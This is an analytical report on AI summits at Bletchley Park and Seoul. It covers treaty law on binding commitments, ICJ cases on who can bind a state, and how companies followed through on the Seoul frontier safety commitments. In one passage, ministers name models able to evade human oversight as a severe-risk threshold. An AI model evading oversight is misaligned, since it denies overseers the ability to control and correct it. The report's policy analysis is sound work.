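# Do intergovernmental AI summits produce binding commitments, and does the rank of delegations affect what follows?

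## What makes a commitment binding, and why a delegation's rank might matter

An intergovernmental AI summit is a meeting at which states negotiate a common position on artificial intelligence, often with companies and researchers present. Since 2023, governments have held a series of these summits and have also argued about AI at the United Nations, in talks on weapons and in meetings between leaders. Most of the resulting texts are political declarations, which states adopt or sign without intending any legal obligation, but a few are treaties. For all of these texts, the questions are whether the states made a binding commitment, meaning a promise that international law obliges them to keep, and whether sending a president rather than a minister or an ambassador affected what followed.

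Whether a commitment is legally binding does not settle whether a state will keep it, because states can break treaties and can keep promises that no law enforces. The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis with an informal agreement, as Lipson points out in *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991). His notes also discuss SALT II, an arms control treaty that the United States never ratified. In March 1981 the State Department announced that the country "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviets held back too. President Reagan, who thought that the agreement "simply legitimizes an arms race", repeated the pledge in 1982 and again in 1985, while accusing Moscow of violating both its legal obligations and its political commitments. Moscow denied the accusations.

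Follow-through is doing what a text promised, for whatever reason, and the text's effect is the part of that follow-through that would not have happened without it. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) leaves compliance out of its definition of legal form for a related reason. If obedience were part of what makes a rule legal, nobody could ask whether legal rules increase obedience.

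### From an agreed text to a treaty in force

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (VCLT)* (1969) sets out the rules on how states make treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a document's title does not determine whether it is a treaty.

States first adopt a text, which fixes its wording but does not commit them to carry it out. All the states that drew up the text must consent to its adoption, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless the same majority chooses another rule. Some bodies work by consensus instead, so one objecting state can stop a decision.

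The next step is signature, which can create the obligation by itself if the treaty provides for that or the negotiating states agreed on it in some other way. If the states also require ratification, signing only records support for the text, and a state consents later by ratifying the treaty. Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts the treaty's obligations, and in many countries parliament must vote first. The government then exchanges its instrument of ratification with its partners or deposits it with whoever keeps the treaty's records. A state that has signed but not yet ratified has a limited duty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

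A treaty binds the states that have ratified it from the date it enters into force. The treaty usually sets the condition for this, such as a minimum number of ratifications; if it sets none, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound. The parties must then perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to. Other states have no obligations under it unless they agree to them. Entry into force can take years. States could sign the Vienna Convention itself from May 1969, but it bound none of them until January 1980, after thirty-five had ratified it.

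News that a country has "signed" something at a summit is therefore hard to interpret without the text. A signature endorses a political declaration, but on a treaty it is often a middle step in a process that can stall for years.

### Who can bind a state, and what does

Treaty law gives rank a defined role in one place, Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A representative normally needs full powers, a document from the state's competent authority designating them to act for the state in making a treaty. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can perform every act in concluding a treaty without this document, by virtue of their office. Ambassadors, and delegates accredited to a conference, can adopt a treaty's text without full powers, but their post alone does not let them consent to the treaty on the state's behalf.

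A minister for technology or digital affairs cannot bind the state by virtue of office alone. The minister can do so by producing full powers, a document authorizing them to act for the state, or without one if the practice of the states concerned shows that they intended not to require it. If someone acts without authority, the state can confirm the act afterwards. Legally, then, there is little difference between a president and a junior official who holds full powers.

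To decide whether a text is binding, the International Court of Justice (the United Nations court for disputes between states, often called the World Court) has looked at the text's wording and circumstances. Three of its judgments show how.

In the Aegean Sea case, the International Court of Justice (1978) examined a communiqué that the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey had given to the press in Brussels on 31 May 1975. Nobody had signed or initialled it. In it, they said they had "decided" that the Court should resolve their countries' dispute over the Aegean continental shelf, and Greece relied on that word to bring the case alone. Turkey replied that a joint communiqué is not an agreement under international law, and that if it were, at least Turkey would have had to ratify it.

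The judges knew of no rule that would prevent a communiqué from being an international agreement, so its form did not settle the point. They read it against the diplomatic notes of the preceding months. In February 1975 Turkey had offered to go to the Court jointly, after talks on the terms, and both governments had expected a special agreement to define the questions. The judges saw no sign in the communiqué that Turkey had dropped those conditions. The prime ministers had also brought forward a meeting of experts on the shelf, which would have been odd if they had just agreed to submit the dispute unconditionally, and Greece itself went on calling a special agreement "necessary". By twelve votes to two, the Court found that it had no jurisdiction. It ruled only that the prime ministers had not accepted that one side could sue alone, and it left the two governments to decide what else the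 communiqué might require of them.

Foreign ministers, one step down in rank, did create an obligation in *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions* (1994), an International Court of Justice case between Qatar and Bahrain about islands, shoals and a sea boundary. The foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed minutes of their consultations at a Gulf summit in Doha in December 1990. Under the minutes, the Saudi king would continue mediating until May 1991, after which the parties could take the matter to the Court. Qatar did so in July. Bahrain objected that the minutes were only a record of negotiations, and its foreign minister stated that he had never thought he was committing his country to a legally binding agreement. He added that the constitution would not have let him, since treaties concerning the state's territory took effect only once enacted as law.

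The judges found it unnecessary to ask what he had intended. He had signed a text listing commitments that his government accepted, some of them for immediate application, and he could not later describe it as a political understanding. Nor did it matter that Qatar waited six months before asking the United Nations to register the minutes. Intent is therefore judged from the wording and the circumstances, whatever the signatory had in mind. The constitutional argument concerns a less settled part of the law. *Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a study of the rule on full powers, lists among the open questions how that rule fits with Article 46, which allows a state in some circumstances to treat its consent as invalid because its representative broke domestic law on who may conclude treaties.

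The Nuclear Tests case involved no joint text. New Zealand had sued France over atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. Between June and October 1974 the French president, his office, two of his ministers and the embassy in Wellington all indicated that France was moving its tests underground. They used a communiqué, a diplomatic note, a letter, press conferences, a television interview and a speech at the United Nations. The embassy's note said that the summer's atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events", which New Zealand treated as an escape clause. The International Court of Justice (1974) held that later statements by the president and the defence minister had removed any such proviso and that France had bound itself. A state that makes a public declaration intending to be bound by it is bound, even if no other state replies or offers anything in return.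 The judges added that they read a statement restrictively when it would limit a state's freedom of action.

Rank played a part in this judgment. The court called the president's statements the "most essential" because, given his functions, what he said publicly as head of state was an act of the French state. The defence minister does not hold one of the three offices listed in Article 7, but his statements counted because he was acting under the president's authority.

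The outcomes of these cases do not follow the order of rank. Two prime ministers failed to create the obligation that Greece claimed, while three foreign ministers created one with a set of minutes. The officials' positions determined whether they could speak for the state, but their words and the setting determined whether they created an obligation. These disputes involved a few states and a concrete question, so applying the reasoning to a declaration with dozens of signatories is an inference, but a fairly safe one where the declaration disclaims legal force. A president's signature does not turn such a text into a treaty. Drafters have good reason to include the disclaimer because, as Abbott and colleagues note, lawyers presume that significant agreements between states are binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. The states behind the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a set of East-West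 principles on security and cooperation, indicated that it was not binding by specifying that it could not be registered with the United Nations.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Whether a text is binding is only part of what makes it strong or weak, so Abbott and colleagues describe legalization along three dimensions, each of which is a matter of degree and can vary independently. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds a state, so that others can judge the state's conduct by the rules and procedures of international law. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids. Delegation is how far states have given third parties, such as courts or agencies, the authority to interpret and apply the rule and settle disputes about it.

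Under Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the parties undertake "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm. The obligation is legally binding because the treaty is in force, but it is imprecise. It contains no date, number of warheads or list of measures, so a government that attends talks for decades can claim to be complying. Nor does the article appoint anyone to decide whether it is. Lipson quotes the jurist Richard Baxter's view that, in relations between states, a complaint that the other side has not negotiated in good faith "is mere rhetoric".

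By comparison, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes an embassy's archives and documents "inviolable at any time and wherever they may be". The obligation is unconditional. It is also highly precise, because an official who opens an embassy's files without permission has breached the rule, and both governments will know it. The article is no stronger than the disarmament clause on delegation, because it too names no third party to rule on a breach.

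Whole agreements differ in the same way. The table gives some of the ratings by Abbott and colleagues, who use only "high" and "low" and warn that the order of the rows is indicative.

| Agreement or forum | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
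| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

Political declarations on AI by definition impose little obligation, but they can differ in how precise they are and whether they give an institution a task.

Governments can also soften a formally binding text. The United Nations climate convention requires its parties to act on greenhouse gases, but only after considering their own national priorities and circumstances. Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The articles of the International Monetary Fund require members only to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies. A vague rule can also be stricter than a precise one. Abbott and colleagues imagine motorists who normally drive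 at 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 would change nothing, while an instruction to "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40.

### The argument over voluntary and binding form

Lipson gives several reasons why governments often avoid treaties, even if a treaty puts more at stake when they make a promise. An informal agreement is quick to make and can be kept quiet. It avoids a fight over ratification and a formal, visible national pledge, and the parties can revise it or drop it when circumstances change. These advantages matter for AI because a treaty article about the abilities of current models could be out of date before parliaments had voted on it.

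Voluntary texts can also draw in more states. Abbott and colleagues observe that governments may refuse anything harder when they dispute the norms and guard their sovereignty. The gain is largest when the reluctant government is a major power whose refusal can defeat the purpose of an agreement. For advanced AI, that chiefly means the United States and China, and treaties on climate and landmines have met the same difficulty. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) start from the advantages of exact, binding rules applied by a third party, but still find that states, firms and activists often prefer something softer. A soft text may also harden later. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was aspirational and not very precise, and states afterwards wrote binding obligations into the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

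However, informal agreements are less credible than treaties. Lipson argues that governments use treaties to make their promises more believable by putting the nation's reputation behind them, and the flexibility of an informal deal also makes it easier for a partner to walk away. A state injured by a breach of treaty can make a legal claim, seek reparation and in some circumstances take proportionate countermeasures, while a state disappointed by a voluntary declaration can complain and apply political pressure. Wide membership also means less than it appears to if governments joined because joining required nothing of them.

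It is harder to establish how much the legal difference changes what governments do. Abbott and colleagues wrote in 2000 that the question needed more research. They took states' careful wording of agreements as a sign that states believe the difference is real, but that belief does not show that the law changes their behavior. Comparing how often states keep treaties with how often they keep declarations would not isolate the law's effect either, because governments choose the form. They may accept a binding text only where they expect to comply anyway, or after negotiating its terms down to what they already do.

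### Four ways in which rank could matter

Rank means the office of the person who heads a delegation, from head of state or government down to minister, ambassador or official. Lipson complains that international law treats commitments by heads of state and by lower-level bureaucracies as equally binding, and so misses the political side of both. If rank affects follow-through, the effect is probably political. Four hypotheses about how rank might have this effect seem plausible, and they predict different things.

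One reason rank might matter is authority over ministries. A promise on AI may need money from the finance ministry, cooperation from the defence ministry and a bill from the justice ministry, none of which takes orders from a technology minister. A head of government can instruct them all. The American pledge on SALT II is consistent with this. After the State Department's announcement in 1981, the administration kept arguing for another year, until the president adopted the position himself. If rank matters because of authority, it should help most with promises that involve several ministries, and hardly at all with those that one ministry can carry out alone.

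Rank could also make a public promise harder to break. A prime minister who announces something on camera gives journalists and opponents a quotation to bring up later, whereas few voters will remember what an under-secretary initialled. This effect should occur only where outsiders can recognise a breach, and it should weaken once the leader leaves office. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the leaders of the two superpowers, signed a Basic Principles Agreement in 1972 to set out how their countries would deal with each other. Lipson judged it vague and ambiguous, and thought it wrongly suggested that Washington accepted the Soviet position on peaceful coexistence. The political scientist Alexander George called it a "pseudoagreement". The signatories' rank could not make up for a text that neither side could show the other had broken.

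Rank may instead reflect how interested a government already is. A government that cares about AI, has a policy under way and wants credit for it will send its leader, while an indifferent one will send whoever is available. If so, rank would predict follow-through without causing it.

Finally, rank might matter because leaders attract attention. A leader's visit brings press coverage and gives officials a deadline for having something to announce. That could move money and staff towards a subject even if the declaration contains no real commitments. The activity should then cluster in the weeks before the meeting and fade afterwards, unless someone has written it into a budget or a law.

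Under the signal hypothesis, simple comparisons are misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose twenty governments attend a summit and all promise to set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Ten had already decided to do so, and eight of them send their head of government. The other ten have no such plan, and two of them send theirs. If the summit changes nobody's mind, eight of the ten governments represented by their leader will set up an institute (80 per cent), compared with two of the ten that were not (20 per cent). The gap is 60 percentage points, although the example assumes that neither the promise nor the leader's presence had any effect.

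The bias can also run the other way. If presidents often attend to weaken a text or please the host, rank will look useless even where it helps. The wording of a declaration creates a separate selection problem, because negotiators can fill it with things their governments already plan to do. Compliance scores like those researchers compile for the G7 and G20 count follow-through regardless of its cause, so a higher score for one set of promises does not by itself show a larger effect.

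Dates can rule out some apparent effects of a summit. If a government funded its institute before the invitations went out, the summit did not cause the funding, whoever attended. Researchers can also compare promises that the same government made at the same meeting, some of which one ministry could carry out alone and some of which it could not. This holds the leader's general interest fairly constant. Cancelled trips would be better evidence. When a prime minister who planned to attend stays home because of an election or a flood, the delegation's rank falls without any change in the leader's interest.

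## Bletchley Park and Seoul: the first promises and what was done about them

The first AI summit was on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, north of London. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted it, and other governments sent representatives whose ranks varied widely.

The law firm White & Case lists Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo for the United States. A vice-minister led China's delegation, according to CGTN's *Chinese vice science minister leads delegation to AI Summit in UK* (2023). Most of the other names in the table come from an AFP report in The Jordan Times, *Political and tech leaders tackle AI safety at inaugural summit* (2023).

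| Delegation | Most senior participant | Office |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Rishi Sunak | Prime minister and host |
| United States | Kamala Harris | Vice president |
| China | Wu Zhaohui | Vice-minister of science and technology |
| European Union | Ursula von der Leyen | President of the European Commission |
| Italy | Giorgia Meloni | Prime minister |
| Canada | Justin Trudeau | Prime minister, by video link |
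| Australia | Richard Marles | Deputy prime minister |
| France | Bruno Le Maire | Economy and finance minister |
| Germany | Robert Habeck | Economy and climate minister |

President Joe Biden did not attend the Bletchley Park summit, as the law firm Taylor Wessing noted in *The AI Safety Summit*. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Chancellor Olaf Scholz of Germany were also absent, according to *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) by the consultancy Edelman Global Advisory. A leader's absence was not a reliable sign of indifference, since France was already due to host a later summit when Macron stayed at home.

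The hosts invited China's delegation to the first day but left it out of the more sensitive sessions on the second, so China had no part in the plan for testing models that came out of those sessions. It is not clear that a higher-ranking delegation would have changed this.

### What the countries promised at Bletchley Park

On the first day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They acknowledged that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to cooperate through existing international forums, identify and understand the risks and "as appropriate act" on them, support an international network of safety research, and continue a global dialogue. Each country would also develop its own policies,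 which could differ with national circumstances.

The only future date in the declaration was 2024, when the countries looked forward to meeting again. It has no budget or ratification clause, and it assigns nobody to check what the signatories do. A government could do almost nothing and still comply with it. On Abbott and colleagues' scale, the declaration would rate low on obligation, precision and delegation. The hosts had not aimed for more. Michelle Donelan, the British technology minister, told AFP that the summit "isn't designed to produce a blueprint for global legislation".

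The wide membership did produce a shared description of the problem, which both major powers accepted. Wu said Beijing was ready to work more closely with others on an international "governance framework", according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). New Zealand joined the declaration almost a year later, on 23 October 2024, without having to ratify anything.

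A smaller group went further on the second day. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), a statement Britain issued as chair, covers ten countries and the EU: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The companies taking part were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The statement refers to the government participants as "world leaders", although France and Germany had sent economy ministers.

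The governments accepted a role in making sure that outsiders evaluate frontier models built in their countries, before and after release, for dangers to national security and society. They planned to invest in public testing capacity, "depending on their circumstances", and to share results with other countries where companies would deploy the models. They also planned to work towards common methods and, "in due course", common standards.

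The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reported that countries and companies had agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. That was firmer than the statement itself, in which they only "recognised the importance" of collaborating on such tests. Neither document obliged a company to hand over a particular model by a particular date.

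In late April 2024, Politico reported on four large developers that had agreed at Bletchley Park to open their systems for testing before release. Three of them had not yet given the British testing institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When the magazine asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, the ministry replied that the agreements just reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

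Several participants at Bletchley Park suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, and there was a proposal to make developers prove a model safe before deploying it. The participants put these ideas off to later summits.

### Three texts from Seoul

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second, as Yang (2024) reported in *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting*. Leaders, ministers and companies each produced their own text.

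The leaders adopted the Seoul Declaration and its annex on research cooperation, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (South Korea's presidential office, 2024). The annex lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, the same group that backed the testing statement at Bletchley Park. In the version of the declaration published by Canada's Prime Minister, the leaders support "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes and "strive to promote cooperation" on safety research by nurturing networks between them. A government with no institute and no plan for one could agree to that wording without changing its policy.

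The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). Compared with the Bletchley list, Mexico and New Zealand had joined, while Brazil, China and Ireland were missing. Chinese representatives took part in the day's discussions on safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but China did not join the agreement. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that China did not rule out taking part in future and signed the next summit's text, in Paris.

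The ministers' most specific plan was to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe if nobody takes measures against them. They mentioned models that could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models able to evade human oversight. But they promised only "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit and did not decide who would write them.

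At Seoul, therefore, the lower the rank of the participants, the more precise their commitments were. Leaders endorsed existing efforts, ministers set themselves a task with an approximate date, and companies accepted a list of specific duties.

### The company commitments, one by one

Sixteen organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The policy database AGORA reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). By 7 February 2025, the UK government's official page of the same title (2024) also listed 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, bringing the total to twenty. The commitments are voluntary by their own terms, and companies cannot make treaties,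 so they did not bind any state.

The companies made eight numbered commitments. They promised to show how they were meeting them by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks. The deadline was the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025.

Under Commitment I, a company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under Commitment II, the company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explains how it chose them and gives examples of situations that would cross them. It should take advice from trusted parties, including its home government "as appropriate". According to a note at the end, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

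Commitment III requires the company to explain how it will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within its thresholds. These might change the model's behaviour or protect its weights, the numbers produced by training, from theft. Commitment IV requires explicit procedures for a model whose risks reach a threshold. The company may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

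Suppose a company decides it would be intolerable for its model to help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. It tests a new model and finds that it can give this help. The company then adds filters, trains the model to refuse such requests and repeats the test. If the model still helps, the company must shelve it. The promise is strong, but the company sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result, so a company that sets a lenient threshold may never have to shelve a model.

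The remaining commitments support these four. Companies will keep investing in their ability to carry them out (V) and will assign roles, responsibilities and resources (VI). They will be publicly transparent about implementation, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society (VII). They will explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing the risks and each company's adherence to its framework (VIII).

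Because the science is changing, an escape clause near the beginning allows a company to change how it meets the commitments, provided that it tells the public and gives its reasons.

### The safety institutes and their network

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, at Bletchley Park, and US Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American institute on 1 November 2023. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, counted the two institutes among the summit's major tangible outcomes.

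However, the declaration cannot have caused the institutes. It contains no promise to create one, and the two governments that announced institutes in the same week as the meeting must have been planning them beforehand. The Biden administration had also announced its executive order on AI before the summit. The prospect of the meeting probably affected the timing, since it gave both governments a deadline for having something to announce. That fits the hypothesis that summits work through attention and deadlines, an effect that does not depend on whether a president or a vice president attends.

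By May 2024 Japan and Singapore had also launched institutes, according to a UK government press release. Both had joined the testing group at Bletchley Park and said there that they planned to invest in public capacity, which they did. The summit may have encouraged them, but governments already building an institute would also have been the most likely to join the group.

A summit played a larger part in creating the network between the institutes. No country can create an international network alone, and in their texts at Seoul the leaders expressed a common intention to build one. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that no longer includes the word "safety". Some cooperation would probably have happened anyway, because Britain had already said at Bletchley Park that its institute would work with other countries. But the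 leaders could commit their governments to a joint effort before several of those governments had an institute that could take part.

### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley Park also agreed to support a report on the state of the science (*AI Safety Summit 2023*, UK government, 2023). Britain's technology ministry commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the writing group. The participating countries would have representatives on an advisory panel.

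An interim version appeared in time for Seoul, where ministers said they looked forward to the final version before the Paris summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had a second update on safeguards and risk management in November 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) followed in February 2026.

The report is the clearest case of a promise at the two summits leading to a result. The countries agreed on a defined product, a named person led the work, and one British ministry could commission it without waiting for anyone else. Britain had proposed the idea and might have paid for a similar study without a summit, but it would have found it harder to get other governments to support the study and send representatives to the panel.

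The delegations' rank had little to do with this outcome. The chair's summary records that the digital ministers committed to working together on the report, and China, represented by a vice-minister, was among the countries that welcomed it. This fits the authority hypothesis, because one ministry could manage the task, but a single case cannot confirm it.

### How many companies published a framework

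Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all published safety policies on 27 October 2023, five days before the Bletchley Park summit. In a statement to the UK Parliament, a minister listed the government's encouragement of these publications among the results of the summit preparations. The summit therefore affected what companies made public, but before any delegation arrived.

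These early documents were not the same as the frameworks promised at Seoul. But three developers already had something close to one before May 2024, so for them the Seoul commitments endorsed an existing practice. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes the commitments as drawing inspiration from frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024. Anthropic's dates from September 2023, according to *Published company policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

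*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published a framework by May 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counts at least twelve that had published or announced one, more than half of them in 2025. If these are the same twelve companies, at least seven did so in the first five months of 2025, around the Paris deadline. Three frameworks were already in place before Seoul, so at most two were added in the rest of 2024.

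METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the twelve signatories that have published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In late 2025 it listed six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had not addressed severe risks as the commitments required, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts both IBM and Samsung as having failed to publish, so by its count twelve of the twenty signatories, or 60 per cent, have published.

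Those figures measure follow-through, but the summit may not have caused all of it. Three developers already had frameworks before Seoul, and nine of the other seventeen signatories published one afterwards. The summit therefore added at most nine, and perhaps fewer, because European law was moving in the same direction. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) points out that, before the Paris deadline, a draft EU code of practice for general-purpose AI already asked developers to adopt such a framework. A company preparing for the European rules had a reason to write one whatever it had signed in Seoul. Still, many of the new frameworks appeared around the deadline, which suggests that the summit affected their timing, and perhaps whether smaller companies wrote one at all.

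None of the three Chinese signatories had published. Their government's absence from the ministers' statement may not explain this, because the French company Mistral AI had not published either, although France had joined every text. Chinese developers also had a domestic alternative. In 2024, seventeen of them made separate voluntary commitments to build mechanisms for managing safety risks and to define "realistic safety risk baselines". DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed the Seoul commitments.

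### What independent graders found in the frameworks

A published framework meets the deadline even if it contains little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed grading of the twelve documents and scores them against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

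Researchers scored each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for the highest possible standard. Language such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher first scored three areas and a second scored governance, then two others checked the scores for consistency between companies.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|
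| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |

The median overall score was 18 per cent. A company that copied its peers' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could have made stronger promises than any one of them did.

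The researchers graded the companies' documents against an aspirational standard, so these scores are not percentages of compliance with what the companies promised in Seoul. Some of the criteria, such as a dedicated risk officer, go beyond those promises. The researchers also had no access to internal practice, so a company could score well by writing down promises that it does not keep. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

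Other graders rank the companies differently because they measure different things. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. SaferAI says the difference arises because it focuses on explicit promises, while others also give credit for published research and for model cards, in which developers describe a model and its tests.

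Some of the criteria closely match the Seoul commitments. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate in terms an outsider could verify. Companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would count as such, although the Seoul text had called for thresholds whose breach could be assessed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that OpenAI had not included an explanation of how it defined its thresholds, which Commitment II had specifically asked for.

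Companies did better on procedures for deciding whether to proceed. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent, and six of those had clear criteria for when a model may go ahead and who decides. But most of their language about pausing left the choice to the company. OpenAI's framework leaves the final decision to its leadership, "including accepting residual risks".

Several companies also tied their standards to what competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a threat. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor had already created the risk without equivalent safeguards. Such clauses have a commercial reason, since a company that stops alone may lose customers without making the world much safer. But if every company adopts the same clause, each one that lowers its standards gives the others grounds to follow.

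It is harder to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that adherence is often unclear, and that Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning outside reviews. Anthropic's review would check whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures had reduced the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research finding that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights.

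### Promises disputed, weakened and withdrawn

In 2025 a group of British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. They relied on the promise of transparency in Commitment VII, which sets no deadline relative to a model's release and allows a company to withhold some information. This vagueness limited what the lawmakers could prove and gave Google room to dispute the charge. They also had no court or agency to take it to. The public pledge did give them something to quote against the company, which is one way a voluntary text can matter.

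The case against xAI is easier to make because its promise was clearer. The company committed in its own framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, as SaferAI points out. An earlier draft of the framework set specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the version it published in August 2025. Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds. The published version also weakened a commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards, replacing it with language about what xAI "may" do.

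Google DeepMind made similar changes. Version 2.0 of its framework defined one threshold using the example of AI research running at twice its 2020 to 2024 rate. Version 3.0 changed this to acceleration beyond "historical rates". The new version also allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. SaferAI found no clear justification for either company's changes, though it acknowledged that some may reflect learning or not affect internal practice. Under the Seoul text, companies may revise their frameworks but are expected to give their reasons publicly. If neither company did so, that is a more definite lapse than a low score.

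Anthropic made a larger change and gave reasons for it. In February 2026 it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SaferAI contrasts Anthropic's extensive public explanation with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

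The wording of the escape clause better supports the view that Anthropic did not break the Seoul commitments by doing this. The clause applies to approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which includes Commitment IV, and the company gave its reasons. On this reading, however, a signatory can withdraw the strongest promise in the text by publishing an explanation. A critic could argue instead that the clause covers only how a company meets its promises, and that a developer prepared to continue above its own threshold has abandoned Commitment IV altogether.

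The summits also deserve only limited credit for the original promise, because Anthropic published the first version of its policy two months before Bletchley Park and eight months before Seoul. The company already had its approach to pausing when it signed the Seoul commitments alongside fifteen other companies, and signing did not prevent the change 21 months later.

Legislators have since given some of these documents legal consequences. Under California's SB-53, companies can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of the commitments in their own public frameworks. Companies still write those commitments themselves, which gives them a reason to promise less. The EU code of practice requires its signatories' frameworks to meet specified criteria. Both rules build on a practice that a few companies began before the summits and that Seoul extended to more companies.

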